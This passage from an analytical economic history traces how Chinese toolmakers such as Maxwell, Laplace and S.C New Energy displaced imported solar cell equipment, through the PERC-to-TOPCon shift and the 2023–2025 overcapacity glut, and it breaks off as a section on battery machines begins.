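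Chinese wire saws replaced imported ones when the cutting method changed. Older saws cut with a slurry of hard grit, which a plain steel wire dragged through the silicon. Diamond wire, which has the abrasive fixed to its surface, cuts faster and wastes less silicon, but the saw has to run the wire at higher speed without breaking it. Gaoce, of Qingdao, converted customers' slurry saws to diamond wire and also sold new machines. The conversions let it work on imported saws inside Chinese factories before it had many of its own there. Monocrystalline wafer makers changed to diamond wire first. Multicrystalline wafers cut this way were too smooth for the usual acid etch, so their makers also needed a new surface treatment called black silicon, and most of them switched only in 2017 and 2018.

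The main advance in diffusion furnaces was low-pressure operation. The dopant gas spreads more evenly through narrow gaps at low pressure, so the furnace can hold more wafers, closer together, without giving some of them a weaker dose. S.C New Energy and CETC's 48th Institute already sold ordinary furnaces and could add pumps and new controls to a design they knew. They also made PECVD furnaces for the film on the front of a cell. PERC cells needed another film, of aluminium oxide, on the rear, and Meyer Burger sold many of the early machines for it. Chinese toolmakers later adapted their tube furnaces to deposit both the aluminium oxide and the silicon nitride that covers it.

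Lasers were an easier market for Chinese firms to enter because older cell lines had no lasers. A factory upgrading to PERC had to buy one to open the rear film, and it had no imported laser to compare with a Chinese one. DR Laser, of Wuhan, became the leading Chinese supplier. It soon faced local competition from Maxwell, which had developed a laser machine and won orders for it by 2018.

Many module plants had never owned a stringer, because their workers soldered cells together by hand. As wages rose, these plants bought their first machines, and Autowell, a Wuxi company founded in 2010, could compete for the orders. Module makers then switched to more and thinner ribbons, and later to cells cut in half. Both changes required new or modified stringers.

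Polysilicon plants also turned to Chinese suppliers for their much larger equipment. These plants purify silicon by turning it into a gas and depositing it on hot rods, and they recycle the by-products in hydrochlorination reactors. GT had supplied many of these reactors to China. Chinese polysilicon output rose from 52,200 tonnes in 2010 to 242,000 tonnes in 2017, but GT seemed to have missed the new wave of investment, according to Bernreuter Research's *Chinese equipment makers capture domestic polysilicon market* (2017). GCL-Poly and other producers gave large contracts to the Chinese suppliers Duble and Sunpower Group (unrelated to the American panel maker SunPower).

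Price gaps are harder to establish than dates, because toolmakers seldom publish prices. Hart writes that Chinese entrants beat German toolmakers on price "without sacrificing too much quality", but gives no percentage for the difference.

### Maxwell and Baccini

Screen printers are the best-documented case, because Maxwell had to disclose its prices, orders and customers when it listed its shares in 2018. Six founders set up the company in Suzhou in September 2010 with 3 million yuan. It applied for three patents on printing methods about five weeks later, so the founders probably already had designs. Baccini, which Applied Materials had bought in January 2008, dominated the Chinese market at the time. Maxwell's other main competitors were ASYS of Germany and DEK of Britain.

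Maxwell sells whole printing lines, which combine several printers with loaders and drying ovens. The silver lines on a cell should be narrow so that they block little light, but a narrow line carries current badly unless it is also tall. Printing a second layer makes the line taller, but if that layer is slightly out of place, the line becomes wider instead and blocks more light. Maxwell used five cameras to locate each cell before the second print and reached an accuracy of plus or minus 5 micrometres. Its prospectus describes this as the first Chinese success in double printing.

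The company also replaced the aluminium carriers that moved cells through the machine with a moving roll of paper, which was faster and gentler on the wafers. It reports that fewer than 0.1% of wafers broke. In 2016 it brought out a line with two parallel lanes that share a frame and some of the electrical parts. A one-lane line could print 2,750 wafers an hour and a two-lane line 5,500. If each cell delivered 5 watts, a typical figure at the time, a two-lane line running continuously could print about 240 MW of cells a year.

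| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | First half of 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average price, one-lane line (million yuan) | 5.24 | 5.88 | 5.50 | 6.24 |
| Average price, two-lane line (million yuan) | – | 10.36 | 11.04 | 11.72 |
| Lines shipped (a two-lane line counts as two) | 24 | 110 | 112 | 93 |
| New orders (million yuan) | 207 | 773 | 1,286 | 1,195 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 104 | 345 | 476 | 357 |

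In 2017, one-lane and two-lane lines both cost about 2,000 yuan for each wafer they could print per hour (5.50 million ÷ 2,750 and 11.04 million ÷ 5,500). The second lane therefore saved floor space but didn't make printing capacity cheaper on average. This comparison slightly overstates the cost of printing capacity on the two-lane line, because customers increasingly ordered it with furnaces, testers and inspection machines that Maxwell bought from other companies. These extras also explain most of the rise in its price.

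Maxwell claims that its machines are better value than European and American ones, but does not quantify the gap with Baccini. China's solar industry association ranked it first among suppliers of newly installed screen printers in China in 2016. The prospectus gives this rank but no percentage share. A broker estimated that the Chinese market for solar machines was worth about 15 billion yuan in 2017, half of it for cell machines. Maxwell's new orders within China that year came to 1.2 billion yuan, or roughly 16% of the cell machine market, although printing is only one of several steps in a cell plant.

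Maxwell's revenue lagged far behind its orders. In 2017 it took orders worth 2.7 times its revenue. By the middle of 2018 it had 2.2 billion yuan of orders not yet recorded as revenue, more than four and a half times its 2017 revenue.

Applied Materials still sells Baccini printers. TaiyangNews' *Applied Materials’ Screen Printing Systems For Metallization* describes a model that can handle up to 11,000 half-cut wafers an hour, or 5,500 whole wafers. That is the same number as Maxwell's two-lane line of 2018, although wafers have since become larger.

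### How Chinese toolmakers caught up

Maxwell planned to win a few leading manufacturers as customers and then use its reputation with them to sell to the rest. Trina Solar, one of the world's largest panel makers, provided 54% of its revenue in 2015, and a second cell maker provided another 28%. Jinko, Canadian Solar and LONGi became important customers over the next two years. The plan made sense after the bust, when NPD Solarbuzz expected the largest manufacturers to account for more than 90% of the spending that toolmakers could compete for.

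The toolmaker could also find rare faults on a large customer's production line. Suppose a printer damages one wafer in 10,000. The fault would probably never appear in a workshop test with a few hundred wafers, but it would appear about every two hours on a line that prints 5,500 wafers an hour, and an engineer beside the machine could look for the cause.

Maxwell's engineers stayed at customers' plants to install and adjust the machines. Its service staff passed problems and requests to the developers, who changed the hardware or software to suit a customer's process. Maxwell had a strong reason to make these changes quickly, because it booked a sale only when the customer accepted the machine. In 2015 acceptance took four to five months, so Maxwell could revise a machine several times before then.

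The product also changed quickly. Some of the lines that customers accepted in 2015 could not print twice. The two-lane line arrived in 2016, and by 2017 its printers were so fast that the line needed faster testers. Maxwell says one weakness of Chinese toolmakers is that their research consists mainly of imitating and modifying imported machines. Months in a customer's plant help with modifying a known machine, whereas a completely new process needs more laboratory research first.

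Foreign toolmakers also learned from Chinese factories in the 2000s, and when Maxwell began, Baccini had far more machines in China than Maxwell did. The two companies probably differed in how cheaply and quickly they could respond to customers. Maxwell claims that being local let it reach customers sooner. This is plausible, but no figures for Baccini's response times are available to test it. As Maxwell grew, however, it took longer to get its machines working well enough for customers to accept them, and in 2017 this took nine to ten months. The lines may have become more complicated, or Maxwell's engineers may have had too many plants to look after.

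Frequent changes in wafers and cells made this learning more valuable. A manufacturer that is happy with its German printers has little reason to risk a new supplier when it adds an identical line. But if it needs double printing, diamond wire or a PERC laser, even its usual supplier has to offer a machine without a long record, so a newcomer can compete on more equal terms. Larger wafers had the same effect from 2019, when manufacturers began adopting sizes that many existing machines could not hold. TOPCon and heterojunction designs gave new suppliers another chance after 2020.

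Solar simulators, which flash artificial sunlight at a finished cell and measure its output, are a useful test of this explanation because Chinese toolmakers were slow to replace them. Maxwell bought most of its simulators from the German companies Halm and Berger and built them into its lines. It spent 63 million yuan with Halm in 2016 and 75 million in the first half of 2018. When its faster printers required faster testers in 2017, it bought more of Berger's high-speed model, at about 960,000 yuan each. The design change reopened the market for simulators, but to another German company rather than a Chinese one.

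This may be because a factory can't easily judge a simulator by trying it out. It can count broken wafers and compare two printers directly, but it can only check a new simulator's accuracy against one it already trusts. Errors are also expensive, since manufacturers sell cells by the watt. If a line makes 240 MW of cells a year and they sell for 1 yuan a watt, a simulator that reads 1% too low costs its owner 2.4 million yuan a year. Maxwell paid an average of about 820,000 yuan for a simulator in 2017, only 7% of the price of a two-lane line, so switching to even a free one would not have been worth the risk.

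Chinese firing furnaces, which heat the printed silver until it makes contact with the silicon, probably replaced imported ones much faster. In 2016 the American company Despatch was among Maxwell's five largest suppliers, selling it 18 million yuan of firing furnaces. In 2017 Despatch was no longer in the top five, and Maxwell bought 70 million yuan of firing furnaces and related equipment from a Suzhou company, Nanbei Shenke. If Nanbei Shenke made these furnaces rather than reselling imports, the change took about a year. A factory can check a firing furnace by measuring the cells that come out of it, if it has a good simulator.

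### Company counts and patent shares

By 2016 China had more solar equipment companies than any other country, according to WIPO.

| Headquarters | Companies | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| China | 381 | 41% |
| United States | 152 | 16% |
| Germany | 125 | 13% |
| Japan | 70 | 7% |
| South Korea | 53 | 6% |
| Taiwan | 44 | 5% |
| Italy | 18 | 2% |
| Switzerland | 15 | 2% |
| Rest of the world | 81 | 8% |

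Like the supplier counts for 2009, these figures do not account for company size, so they do not show that China had 41% of the market. Switzerland had only 15 companies, but one of them, Meyer Burger, was among the largest in the world. The count shows that Chinese manufacturers had plenty of local suppliers to choose from, but it is little evidence of which suppliers they chose.

Patent shares can overstate or understate China's progress. WIPO found that China accounted for about a third of all patent filings for solar production equipment in 2011–2015. In the narrower group of patents that clearly concern machines for crystalline or alternative cells, the United States had almost half, and China had a very low share, behind Japan and South Korea. Yet Chinese toolmakers were catching up in crystalline cell machines during those years.

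China's share of patent filings rose partly because other countries filed fewer patents. Filings for production equipment fell by around 60% between 2012 and 2015, most steeply in the United States and Japan, so a country's share could rise even if its own filings fell. Chinese applicants filed mostly at home, and only 1.7% of their solar inventions from 1995 to 2015 led to an application in the United States.

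The low Chinese share of cell-machine patents is also misleading, because companies still kept their most important process improvements secret. Maxwell had 13 invention patents in 2018, two years after it became the leading supplier of new screen printers in China. Applied Materials filed an average of about 41 solar patents a year from 2010 to 2014. Those patents covered many products besides printers, but they didn't protect Baccini's position in China.

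### Did subsidies drive out better toolmakers?

Hart, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that China's success seriously harmed innovation. State support let solar manufacturers build too many factories and sell panels at a loss, so their foreign competitors could not earn enough to pay for risky research. Suntech alone received $3.7 billion in low-interest loans from local state-owned banks between 2005 and 2012.

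Hart is mainly concerned about technology that the industry might otherwise have developed. Of 34 start-ups that made thin-film panels, which use a very thin active layer instead of a silicon wafer, 27 left the business. Patents filed jointly in the United States, Europe and Japan peaked around 2010 and then fell sharply, by more than 90% for German and Japanese inventors. Hart thinks that with less subsidised competition, more research-intensive panel makers would have survived, along with the German equipment industry. Silicon cells might then have improved faster, and thin film might have kept a larger share of the market.

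Other researchers give subsidies a smaller role. A team from MIT and the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that a Chinese panel cost about 20% less than an American one in 2012, and attributed a sixth of that difference, or a little over 3 percentage points, to subsidies. It attributed the rest to larger factories and better supply chains. Hart replies that this is "a distinction without a difference", because Chinese companies could not have built such large factories without state-directed finance. The objection is fair, since the calculation takes the size of the factories as given, but it doesn't show how large they would have become with ordinary finance.

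Another reply is that new industries often settle on one design anyway. Companies try many designs at first, then most adopt the same one and compete to make it cheaply. On this view, Chinese manufacturers benefited from the success of crystalline silicon but did not cause it. Hart accepts that this is possible, and that panel prices might have fallen more slowly without the subsidies.

Hart writes that research intensity, meaning research spending as a share of revenue, collapsed across the industry. But WIPO found that it rose at almost all the major companies between 2010 and 2015, including from 1% to 3.5% at Trina and from 5% to 17.2% at Meyer Burger. Both can be true if sales moved to companies with lower research intensity. Suppose one company spends 5% of its revenue on research and has 80% of the market, while another spends 1% and has 20%. The industry average is 4.2%. If each company's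 research intensity rises by one percentage point but they swap market shares, the average falls to 2.8%. WIPO's figures also leave out many companies that failed, and Meyer Burger's ratio rose partly because its revenue had collapsed.

The order of events weakens Hart's case as it applies to toolmakers. GT and Centrotherm got into trouble in 2012, when their customers stopped buying machines, but according to Maxwell, even one-lane Chinese printers did not mature until 2014 or later. Excess factory capacity hurt the foreign toolmakers before Chinese competitors took many of their orders. Subsidies helped create that excess, so they are partly to blame. But the same subsidised manufacturers had also placed many of the orders that made up the billion-dollar backlogs at GT, Centrotherm, Meyer Burger and Applied Materials.

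Chinese toolmakers also had state help. A fund owned by the local development zone held 11.5% of Maxwell before the company listed. In 2017 Maxwell also received 29 million yuan in value-added tax refunds on its software, equal to 22% of its net profit. Its net profit that year was 27% of revenue and would have been more than 20% without the refunds, so Maxwell was not selling its machines at a loss to drive out Baccini.

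Hart's argument is stronger for machines that nobody went on to develop. Factories that use a printer or a furnace can help the toolmaker improve it, but a new kind of cell has no factories yet, so someone has to pay to develop its machines before there are customers. After the bust, few foreign toolmakers could afford to. Meyer Burger kept working on heterojunction machines, but in 2020 it decided to stop selling them to other manufacturers and use them to make its own panels.

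## New cell designs built on Chinese machines, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 solar manufacturers needed a successor to PERC. Frost & Sullivan (2026) puts the theoretical efficiency limit of a PERC cell at 24.5%, only one percentage point above what factories eventually achieved. A Chinese cell maker paid the consultancy 600,000 yuan for research to include in its Hong Kong listing document. The limits for TOPCon, heterojunction and back-contact cells lie between 28.5% and 29.1%. Few factories made any of these designs in 2020, so toolmakers had fewer proven machines to imitate.

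### From a German laboratory to Chinese furnaces

The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany did much to develop TOPCon. Its researchers used PECVD to deposit the doped silicon layer on a cell with boron at the front, as *Towards industrial manufacturing of TOPCon* describes. The first factories instead used low-pressure chemical vapour deposition (LPCVD) furnaces, which use heat alone to deposit a film from a gas onto the wafers. At the beginning of 2020, only a few companies, including Trina, Jolywood and JinkoSolar, had started pilot or full production. *TOPCon technology* reports that all of them used LPCVD, partly because suitable machines already existed.

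One maker of such machines, the French company Semco, had supplied LG in South Korea. By 2023 Semco claimed more than six years of experience with TOPCon in mass production, according to TaiyangNews' *Deposition Tools For TOPCon Solar Cell Production*. Chinese toolmakers developed the TOPCon machines that most of the industry went on to use, but they did not build the first ones.

Laplace, a Shenzhen company founded in 2016, combined a copied idea with its own designs. In TaiyangNews' *LPCVD For TOPCon Processing*, Zhang Yao of Laplace acknowledged that the company followed Semco in laying wafers flat in the furnace, but said that "the similarities end there." Laplace designed its own wafer carrier and heating system, and made the reaction chamber from quartz instead of the stainless steel Semco used.

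Yicai Global reports that Laplace had no volume sales until 2020. Its revenue rose from 104 million yuan in 2021 to 2.97 billion in 2023, according to a broker's note, *拉普拉斯（688726.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2024). The brokers credit it with the first mass-produced boron diffusion machines for the new cells, and write that JinkoSolar and LONGi set more than ten TOPCon efficiency records with the help of its LPCVD process. Several large customers also formed shareholding ties with Laplace, and Linton, the maker of crystal pullers, owns 15% of it. Such investors may help pay for a machine before the cell it makes has a market.

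### What TOPCon adds to a PERC line

| Step | PERC | TOPCon |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wafer | Contains boron | Contains phosphorus |
| Texturing | Wet bench | Wet bench |
| Front junction | Phosphorus diffusion | Boron diffusion |
| Rear contact layers | None | Thin oxide, then doped silicon |
| Removal of stray silicon | None | Extra wet bench |
| Aluminium oxide film | Rear | Front |
| Silicon nitride film | Front and rear | Front and rear |
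| Laser openings in the rear film | Yes | No |
| Printing and firing | Yes | Yes |

Boron is harder to diffuse than phosphorus. In the usual process, boron tribromide reacts with oxygen to form boron oxide, which boils at 1,860 °C. The furnace runs at only 900 to 1,100 °C, so the oxide reaches the wafers as a liquid and spreads unevenly. A glass containing boron also makes the quartz parts stick together, so they need frequent maintenance. This account comes from *LAPLACE boosts N-type boron expansion for cost reduction and mass production*, a supplier's article in PV Tech that presents Laplace's flat loading and low pressure as the remedy. Other toolmakers adopted similar solutions. TaiyangNews' *LAPLACE Low-Pressure Furnaces With Horizontal Wafer Orientation* reports that all 14 diffusion furnaces in a 2025 survey work at low pressure and that flat loading is becoming more popular.

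The next new machine makes the rear contact. It first forms an oxide 1.5 to 2 nanometres thick, which keeps charges from being lost at the silicon surface but is thin enough for them to tunnel through. On top, it deposits 50 to 100 nanometres of silicon containing phosphorus (Gatz, 2026, *Rethinking the next wave of TOPCon production*). Some of that silicon usually wraps around the edges onto the front, where it would interfere with the boron junction. An extra wet bench has to etch away this silicon, which the industry calls wraparound.

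The other machines needed fewer changes. A manufacturer could keep its texturing baths, nitride machines and printers, and add boron furnaces, rear deposition machines and more wet benches.

### Competing ways to make the rear layers

An LPCVD furnace holds a large batch of wafers in quartz tubes. Laplace's current model works at 580 to 620 °C and about 0.03% of atmospheric pressure, and deposits 0.08 to 0.13 nanometres of silicon a second, according to TaiyangNews' *LAPLACE's LPCVD Tool For TOPCon Solar Cells*. A layer 110 to 150 nanometres thick therefore takes 14 to 31 minutes to grow. The full cycle on an earlier Laplace model took 110 minutes, so loading, pumping, heating and cooling probably took up most of the time. If so, fitting more wafers into a batch raises output more than growing the film faster.

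Laplace placed two wafers in each slot with their fronts together. In 2023 that raised the furnace's rated speed from 4,000 to 7,500 wafers an hour, but most factories still used one wafer per slot to limit wraparound. By 2025 the company said it had wraparound under control with two wafers per slot, at 8,600 wafers an hour. If each cell delivers 8 watts, a furnace running continuously at that speed can process about 0.6 GW of cells a year.

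Semco's furnace processed 4,547 wafers an hour in 2023 and added the phosphorus in the same run. Laplace's figure of 7,500 an hour is not directly comparable, because it was based on another machine adding the phosphorus. With one wafer per slot, Laplace's furnace was slower than Semco's even without having to add phosphorus.

Silicon also builds up on the furnace's quartz parts, which used to last about four months. Laplace told TaiyangNews, for *Deposition Technologies Compete In TOPCon Manufacturing*, that its wafer carriers now last six months and its tubes last twelve months. The furnace still needs eight hours of cleaning after every 90 runs.

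PECVD works at lower temperatures than LPCVD and adds phosphorus while the silicon grows, although Laplace says the wafers then need heat treatment to activate it. Leadmicro, a leading supplier of PECVD machines, offers one that processes 6,800 wafers an hour and lets operators maintain its electrodes while the tube is still hot. S.C New Energy sells a competing machine, which it calls PE-poly. In its annual report for 2024, the company describes PE-poly as the mainstream route for TOPCon and claims a leading share of the TOPCon equipment market, but gives no figure. TaiyangNews treats both LPCVD and PECVD as mainstream.

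Atomic layer deposition (ALD) exposes the wafers to one gas at a time, and each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre. It can therefore make a very thin, even oxide in 15 or 20 cycles, but the silicon layer would take about a thousand. A single Leadmicro machine uses a plasma version of ALD for the oxide and PECVD for the silicon.

| Method | Toolmaker | Wafers an hour | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---:|---|
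| LPCVD | Laplace | 8,600 | Wraparound; silicon builds up on the quartz |
| PECVD | Leadmicro | 6,800 | Separate heat treatment; electrode maintenance |
| ALD oxide and PECVD silicon | Leadmicro | 7,100 | Separate heat treatment; electrode maintenance |

Yield and cost are harder to compare. Laplace claims that its furnace leaves more than 99.9% of wafers intact, which would mean fewer than nine broken wafers an hour at full speed, but Leadmicro and S.C New Energy have not published a comparable figure. The toolmakers also do not publish prices. LPCVD has higher quartz costs, PECVD needs the extra heat treatment, and both need the wet bench afterwards. Since cost-conscious manufacturers were still buying both in 2025, the difference in total cost was probably small.

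A German toolmaker, VON ARDENNE, promotes a fourth method, sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target and coats only one side of the wafer. Gatz, a vice president there, calculates that a 4–5 GW line would need eight sputtering machines, compared with up to 42 pieces of equipment for the Chinese process. Seven to nine of Laplace's furnaces would be enough for the rear layers, so the 42 must include machines for other films, wet benches and wafer handling, or smaller models. Sputtering also avoids phosphine, which is highly toxic, and silane, which can catch fire in air. Chinese factories have long experience with both gases and buy them cheaply, so this advantage matters more elsewhere.

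### Heterojunction and back-contact machines

Heterojunction cells take fewer steps to make than TOPCon cells. A wet bench cleans and textures the wafer, PECVD machines coat both sides with amorphous silicon, sputtering machines add a transparent conducting film, and printers apply a silver paste that hardens at low temperature. Maxwell, which already made the printers, also developed the coating machines, and it became the main Chinese seller of complete heterojunction lines after Meyer Burger stopped selling its own.

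But a PERC line is of little use to a heterojunction manufacturer, because its hot diffusion and firing furnaces would ruin the amorphous silicon. Nearly every heterojunction line therefore had to be new, and Frost & Sullivan rank heterojunction equipment as more expensive than TOPCon equipment. China's solar industry association put the average efficiency of heterojunction cells at 25.6% in 2024, only 0.2 percentage points above TOPCon's, and the gap was the same in 2025. S.C New Energy, which also makes heterojunction machines, only matched the industry's average efficiency on its own pilot line in 2024.

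Back-contact cells were more efficient, averaging 26.5% in 2025. They have no metal on the front to block light, so the positive and negative contacts sit side by side on the rear. Lasers cut the pattern that separates the contacts, and the printer and tester must align with much finer features. Back-contact cells based on TOPCon form their oxide and silicon layers with the same LPCVD step as TOPCon cells, according to TaiyangNews' *LPCVD Route For TOPCon*. Laplace could therefore sell related furnaces for both designs. S.C New Energy was developing lasers and testers for back-contact cells.

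In late 2024 the equipment for a back-contact line cost more than twice as much as for a TOPCon line, and a larger share of its cells were defective, according to EnergyTrend. A few manufacturers were developing the back-contact process closely with their toolmakers. A newcomer could buy the main TOPCon machines from several Chinese companies but could not easily buy the back-contact process.

### The switch from PERC to TOPCon

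Frost & Sullivan's figures for world cell shipments, in gigawatts, show how quickly TOPCon took over.

| Design | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PERC | 164.0 | 248.3 | 331.4 | 129.5 | 49.6 |
| TOPCon | 4.8 | 18.6 | 126.6 | 410.8 | 566.7 |
| Back-contact | 0.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 16.1 | 31.7 |
| Heterojunction | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 37.3 |
| Other | 39.0 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
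| Total | 208.2 | 325.8 | 544.9 | 605.4 | 694.8 |

By Frost & Sullivan's figures, TOPCon shipments grew almost 120-fold in four years and made up 82% of the total in 2025. The industry association puts that share at 87.6%, according to Laplace's annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026). It is unclear whether back-contact or heterojunction cells sold more that year. The association gives back-contact cells 6.7% of the market and heterojunction 2.6%, while Frost & Sullivan's figures work out at 4.6% and 5.4%.

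PERC shipments doubled between 2021 and 2023, and manufacturers made their last investments in PERC lines as late as 2023. Some of those lines were nearly new when TOPCon made them obsolete.

No source divides TOPCon capacity exactly between new lines and converted PERC lines. EnergyTrend, for example, expected nearly 200 TOPCon orders in 2024 but counted new lines and upgrades together. Gatz writes that the industry replaced about 500 GW of PERC capacity and expanded to around 1,000 GW of TOPCon. This gives a rough minimum of 500 GW for new lines, assuming manufacturers converted every PERC line and none gained capacity in the process. The true figure is probably higher, because some PERC lines were still running in 2025 and others were too old or too small to be worth converting.

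By 2025 most upgrades in China were to TOPCon lines themselves. Laplace lists machines that repair the edges of cut cells, lasers that thin the rear silicon where it absorbs too much light, and changes to the cells' metal lines. These orders are much smaller than one for a complete line, but manufacturers with no reason to add capacity still placed them.

### The glut

Cell makers had built far more capacity than the market needed.

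| World solar cells (GW) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supply | 799.9 | 1,134.3 | 1,105.8 |
| Demand | 551.8 | 611.3 | 614.3 |
| Surplus | 248.1 | 523.0 | 491.5 |

Frost & Sullivan do not define supply, but they must mean what factories could have made, since shipments in 2024 were only 605 GW. If so, demand would have used 54% of the world's cell-making capacity in 2024. The average price of a standard TOPCon-type cell fell from 1.26 yuan a watt at the end of 2022 to 0.27 yuan at the end of 2025, partly because silicon wafers became cheaper.

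The cell maker that commissioned the research made a gross profit of 920 million yuan in 2023 and a gross loss of 323 million in 2024, according to its own accounts, but returned to profit in 2025. The five largest Chinese solar manufacturers cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and more than 40 smaller companies went bankrupt, sold themselves or left the market, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, a study by the American think tank CSIS.

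Some large manufacturers were still losing money in 2026. Tongwei lost 5.1 billion yuan in the first half of the year, according to EnergyTrend (2026), and JA Solar lost 2.7 billion, according to TaiyangNews' *JA Solar Shipped 22.25 GW Solar Modules In H1 2026* (2026). Both had been among S.C New Energy's largest customers.

### How the glut reached the toolmakers

World sales of solar production equipment grew from $1.75 billion in 2013 to $16.05 billion in 2023, according to *光伏电池设备持续深耕，碳化硅设备打开向上空间* (孙 and 朱, 2025). Orders then fell even though cell shipments kept rising, because a manufacturer that stops expanding can keep making cells with its existing machines. S.C New Energy's 2024 annual report records the change by number of units, counting single furnace tubes as well as whole machines.

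| S.C New Energy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Units made | 34,082 | 13,210 |
| Units shipped | 34,093 | 13,006 |
| Units booked as sales | 9,906 | 22,136 |

The company's production fell by 61% in 2024, but its revenue more than doubled because customers were accepting machines it had shipped earlier. Over the two years it shipped about 15,000 more units than it booked as sales. Unless customers sent some back, those units were still waiting for acceptance at the end of 2024. The company's workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2023 to about 4,000 in 2024, based on its reported research staff of 1,128 (16% of the workforce) in 2023 and 1,221 (30%) in 2024.

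Customers could pay for much of an order well before they accepted the machines. An unnamed leading solar company had ordered machines worth 3.07 billion yuan from S.C New Energy. By the end of 2024 it had paid 1.70 billion, or 55%, but S.C New Energy counted only 7% of the contract as fulfilled. Laplace was in a similar position. In June 2024 it had orders worth 11.67 billion yuan, of which it had already shipped 8.48 billion yuan's worth, according to 孙 and 朱. Customers had little reason to hurry acceptance, because it would trigger another payment for a machine whose cells might sell at a loss.

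Delays also increased the risk that customers would never pay. S.C New Energy wrote off 664 million yuan for doubtful bills in 2024, up from 72 million the year before. It wrote down its inventory and money due under contracts by another 765 million, up from 342 million. Together these losses came to 1.43 billion yuan, about half its net profit of 2.76 billion.

The earlier fall in orders reduced S.C New Energy's revenue in 2025, by 18% to 15.5 billion yuan. The decline came late in the year. In the fourth quarter, revenue was 64% lower than a year earlier and the company made a small loss, according to 市值风云 (2026), a Chinese investment publication. In the first half of 2026, revenue fell by 67% to 2.73 billion yuan and net profit by 80% to 375 million yuan, according to the company's half-year summary, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026).

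Laplace's revenue fell only 5% in 2025, to 5.46 billion yuan. Its fourth quarter was its weakest, with a small loss excluding one-off gains.

Customer deposits give an earlier signal than revenue. At S.C New Energy they fell from 6.48 billion yuan in September 2025 to 4.61 billion in December, which 市值风云 took to mean that the company was running out of orders. But by March 2026 they had slipped only to 4.59 billion, so new deposits had nearly replaced those on the machines that customers accepted. If customers had paid 30% to 60% of the price, the March deposits would cover orders worth 7.7 to 15.3 billion yuan, or 1.4 to 2.8 years of sales at the early 2026 rate. The company may be having as much trouble getting customers to accept machines as winning new orders, and some of those customers may never complete their purchases.

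The company had enough money to wait, with more than 10 billion yuan in cash and investments and only about 0.8 billion in loans. Its operations generated a net 1.22 billion yuan in cash in the first half of 2026. Write-downs had also dropped to about 40 million yuan in the first quarter, according to a broker's note, *业绩短期承压，半导体及新领域装备创新拓宽增长曲线* (2026). Centrotherm and GT had also entered the 2011–2012 bust with large order books, but S.C New Energy had time to collect deposits during a much bigger boom and kept a good part of the money.

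### Chips and perovskite

Toolmakers looked for customers outside silicon solar cells. S.C New Energy won orders for wet benches that clean silicon and silicon carbide chips, and developed machines that coat foil for batteries. Laplace moved into furnaces for power chips, equipment for packaging chips and scientific instruments. These moves make technical sense, since many of the first Chinese solar machines had come from chip equipment makers. In its 2025 Hong Kong listing document, one supplier of automation for solar cell plants even puts equipment for silicon photonics, which moves data with light, ahead of its solar business.

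Machine makers could stay in solar by building equipment for perovskite cells. Perovskites are crystalline materials that absorb light well in very thin layers, and a perovskite cell on top of a silicon one can use more of the spectrum than silicon alone. LONGi holds the efficiency record for such a tandem cell, at 34.85%. S.C New Energy has built a pilot line and delivered complete perovskite lines to customers, including one for flexible cells.

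None of this has replaced the lost orders yet. S.C New Energy still classed all of its 2025 revenue as solar cell equipment revenue, so its chip business was too small to appear separately. Frost & Sullivan expects perovskite tandems to grow quickly only after 2029.

### Did easily bought machines make the glut worse?

A company with money but no experience could buy TOPCon machines from several Chinese suppliers, or a turnkey line from S.C New Energy. One company in Frost & Sullivan's ranking, identified only as Company D, was founded in Sichuan in 2023. In 2024 it sold 10.5 GW of TOPCon cells to other companies, which made it the fifth-largest seller in the world. It probably would not have grown so fast if it had needed to develop its own process or wait years for its machines.

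Toolmakers also helped finance the expansion by shipping machines before customers had paid in full. Newcomers still acquired some of their competitors' experience with the machines, as they had in the 2000s. Gatz writes that most Chinese cell makers adopted TOPCon at about the same time, and he considers this an advantage because their suppliers could grow with them. It also meant they all added capacity at once.

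Established companies nevertheless caused most of the glut. S.C New Energy's five largest customers provided 46% of its revenue in 2024, and its biggest disclosed contracts were with Tongwei, JA Solar and the unnamed industry leader. EnergyTrend reported in late 2024 that small companies and newcomers from other industries owed only about 10% of toolmakers' unpaid bills. That figure may understate their share of purchases, because a cautious toolmaker would ask an unknown customer to pay more in advance.

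Frost & Sullivan's sales figures allow a rough check. In 2024, Company D and all the sellers outside the top five sold 69 GW of TOPCon cells to other companies. If all of these sellers were newcomers, which is certainly an overestimate, and they used the industry average of 54% of their capacity, they would have had about 129 GW of capacity, a quarter of that year's surplus. Newcomers that made cells only for their own panels would add to this, as would newcomers' plants that ran below that average, but established manufacturers would still account for most of the surplus.

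CSIS gives more weight to finance. After China announced its climate targets in 2020, local governments competed to attract solar factories with land, tax breaks and loans. High profits in 2022 drew in more money, and the change of cell design gave even companies with enough PERC capacity a reason to build. The previous glut, in 2011, arose without a strong Chinese equipment industry, because manufacturers could buy the machines abroad. Chinese toolmakers probably made the second glut larger and quicker to develop by delivering so many machines in 2023, but they would have had far fewer orders without the subsidies and the 2022 profits.

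## Battery machines, from Japanese and Korean imports to Chinese lines

Chinese battery makers also started with imported machines. In the 2000s Japanese and Korean companies such as Sony, Panasonic, Samsung and LG led the production of lithium-ion cells, and toolmakers in both countries had developed their machines alongside these companies. Hirano Tecseed and Toray Engineering of Japan were leading makers of coaters, and Ono Roll and Hitachi made roll presses. Kaido and CKD of Japan and Koem of Korea sold winders. Kataoka of Japan and PNE Solution of Korea sold formation equipment.

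Workers could do some of these jobs by hand. BYD, a Shenzhen company that then made batteries mainly for phones, split assembly into small tasks and gave its workers simple fixtures instead of buying complete Japanese lines. Hand assembly was less suitable for electric car batteries, which contain from about a hundred to several thousand cells. The weakest cell in a series limits what the others can deliver, so battery makers that wanted to supply car companies needed machines that could make nearly identical cells.

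### Which machines Chinese toolmakers replaced first

The table gives rough estimates of when Chinese toolmakers began to win most new orders from battery factories in China.

| Machine | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese challengers | Approximate switch |
|---|---|---|---|
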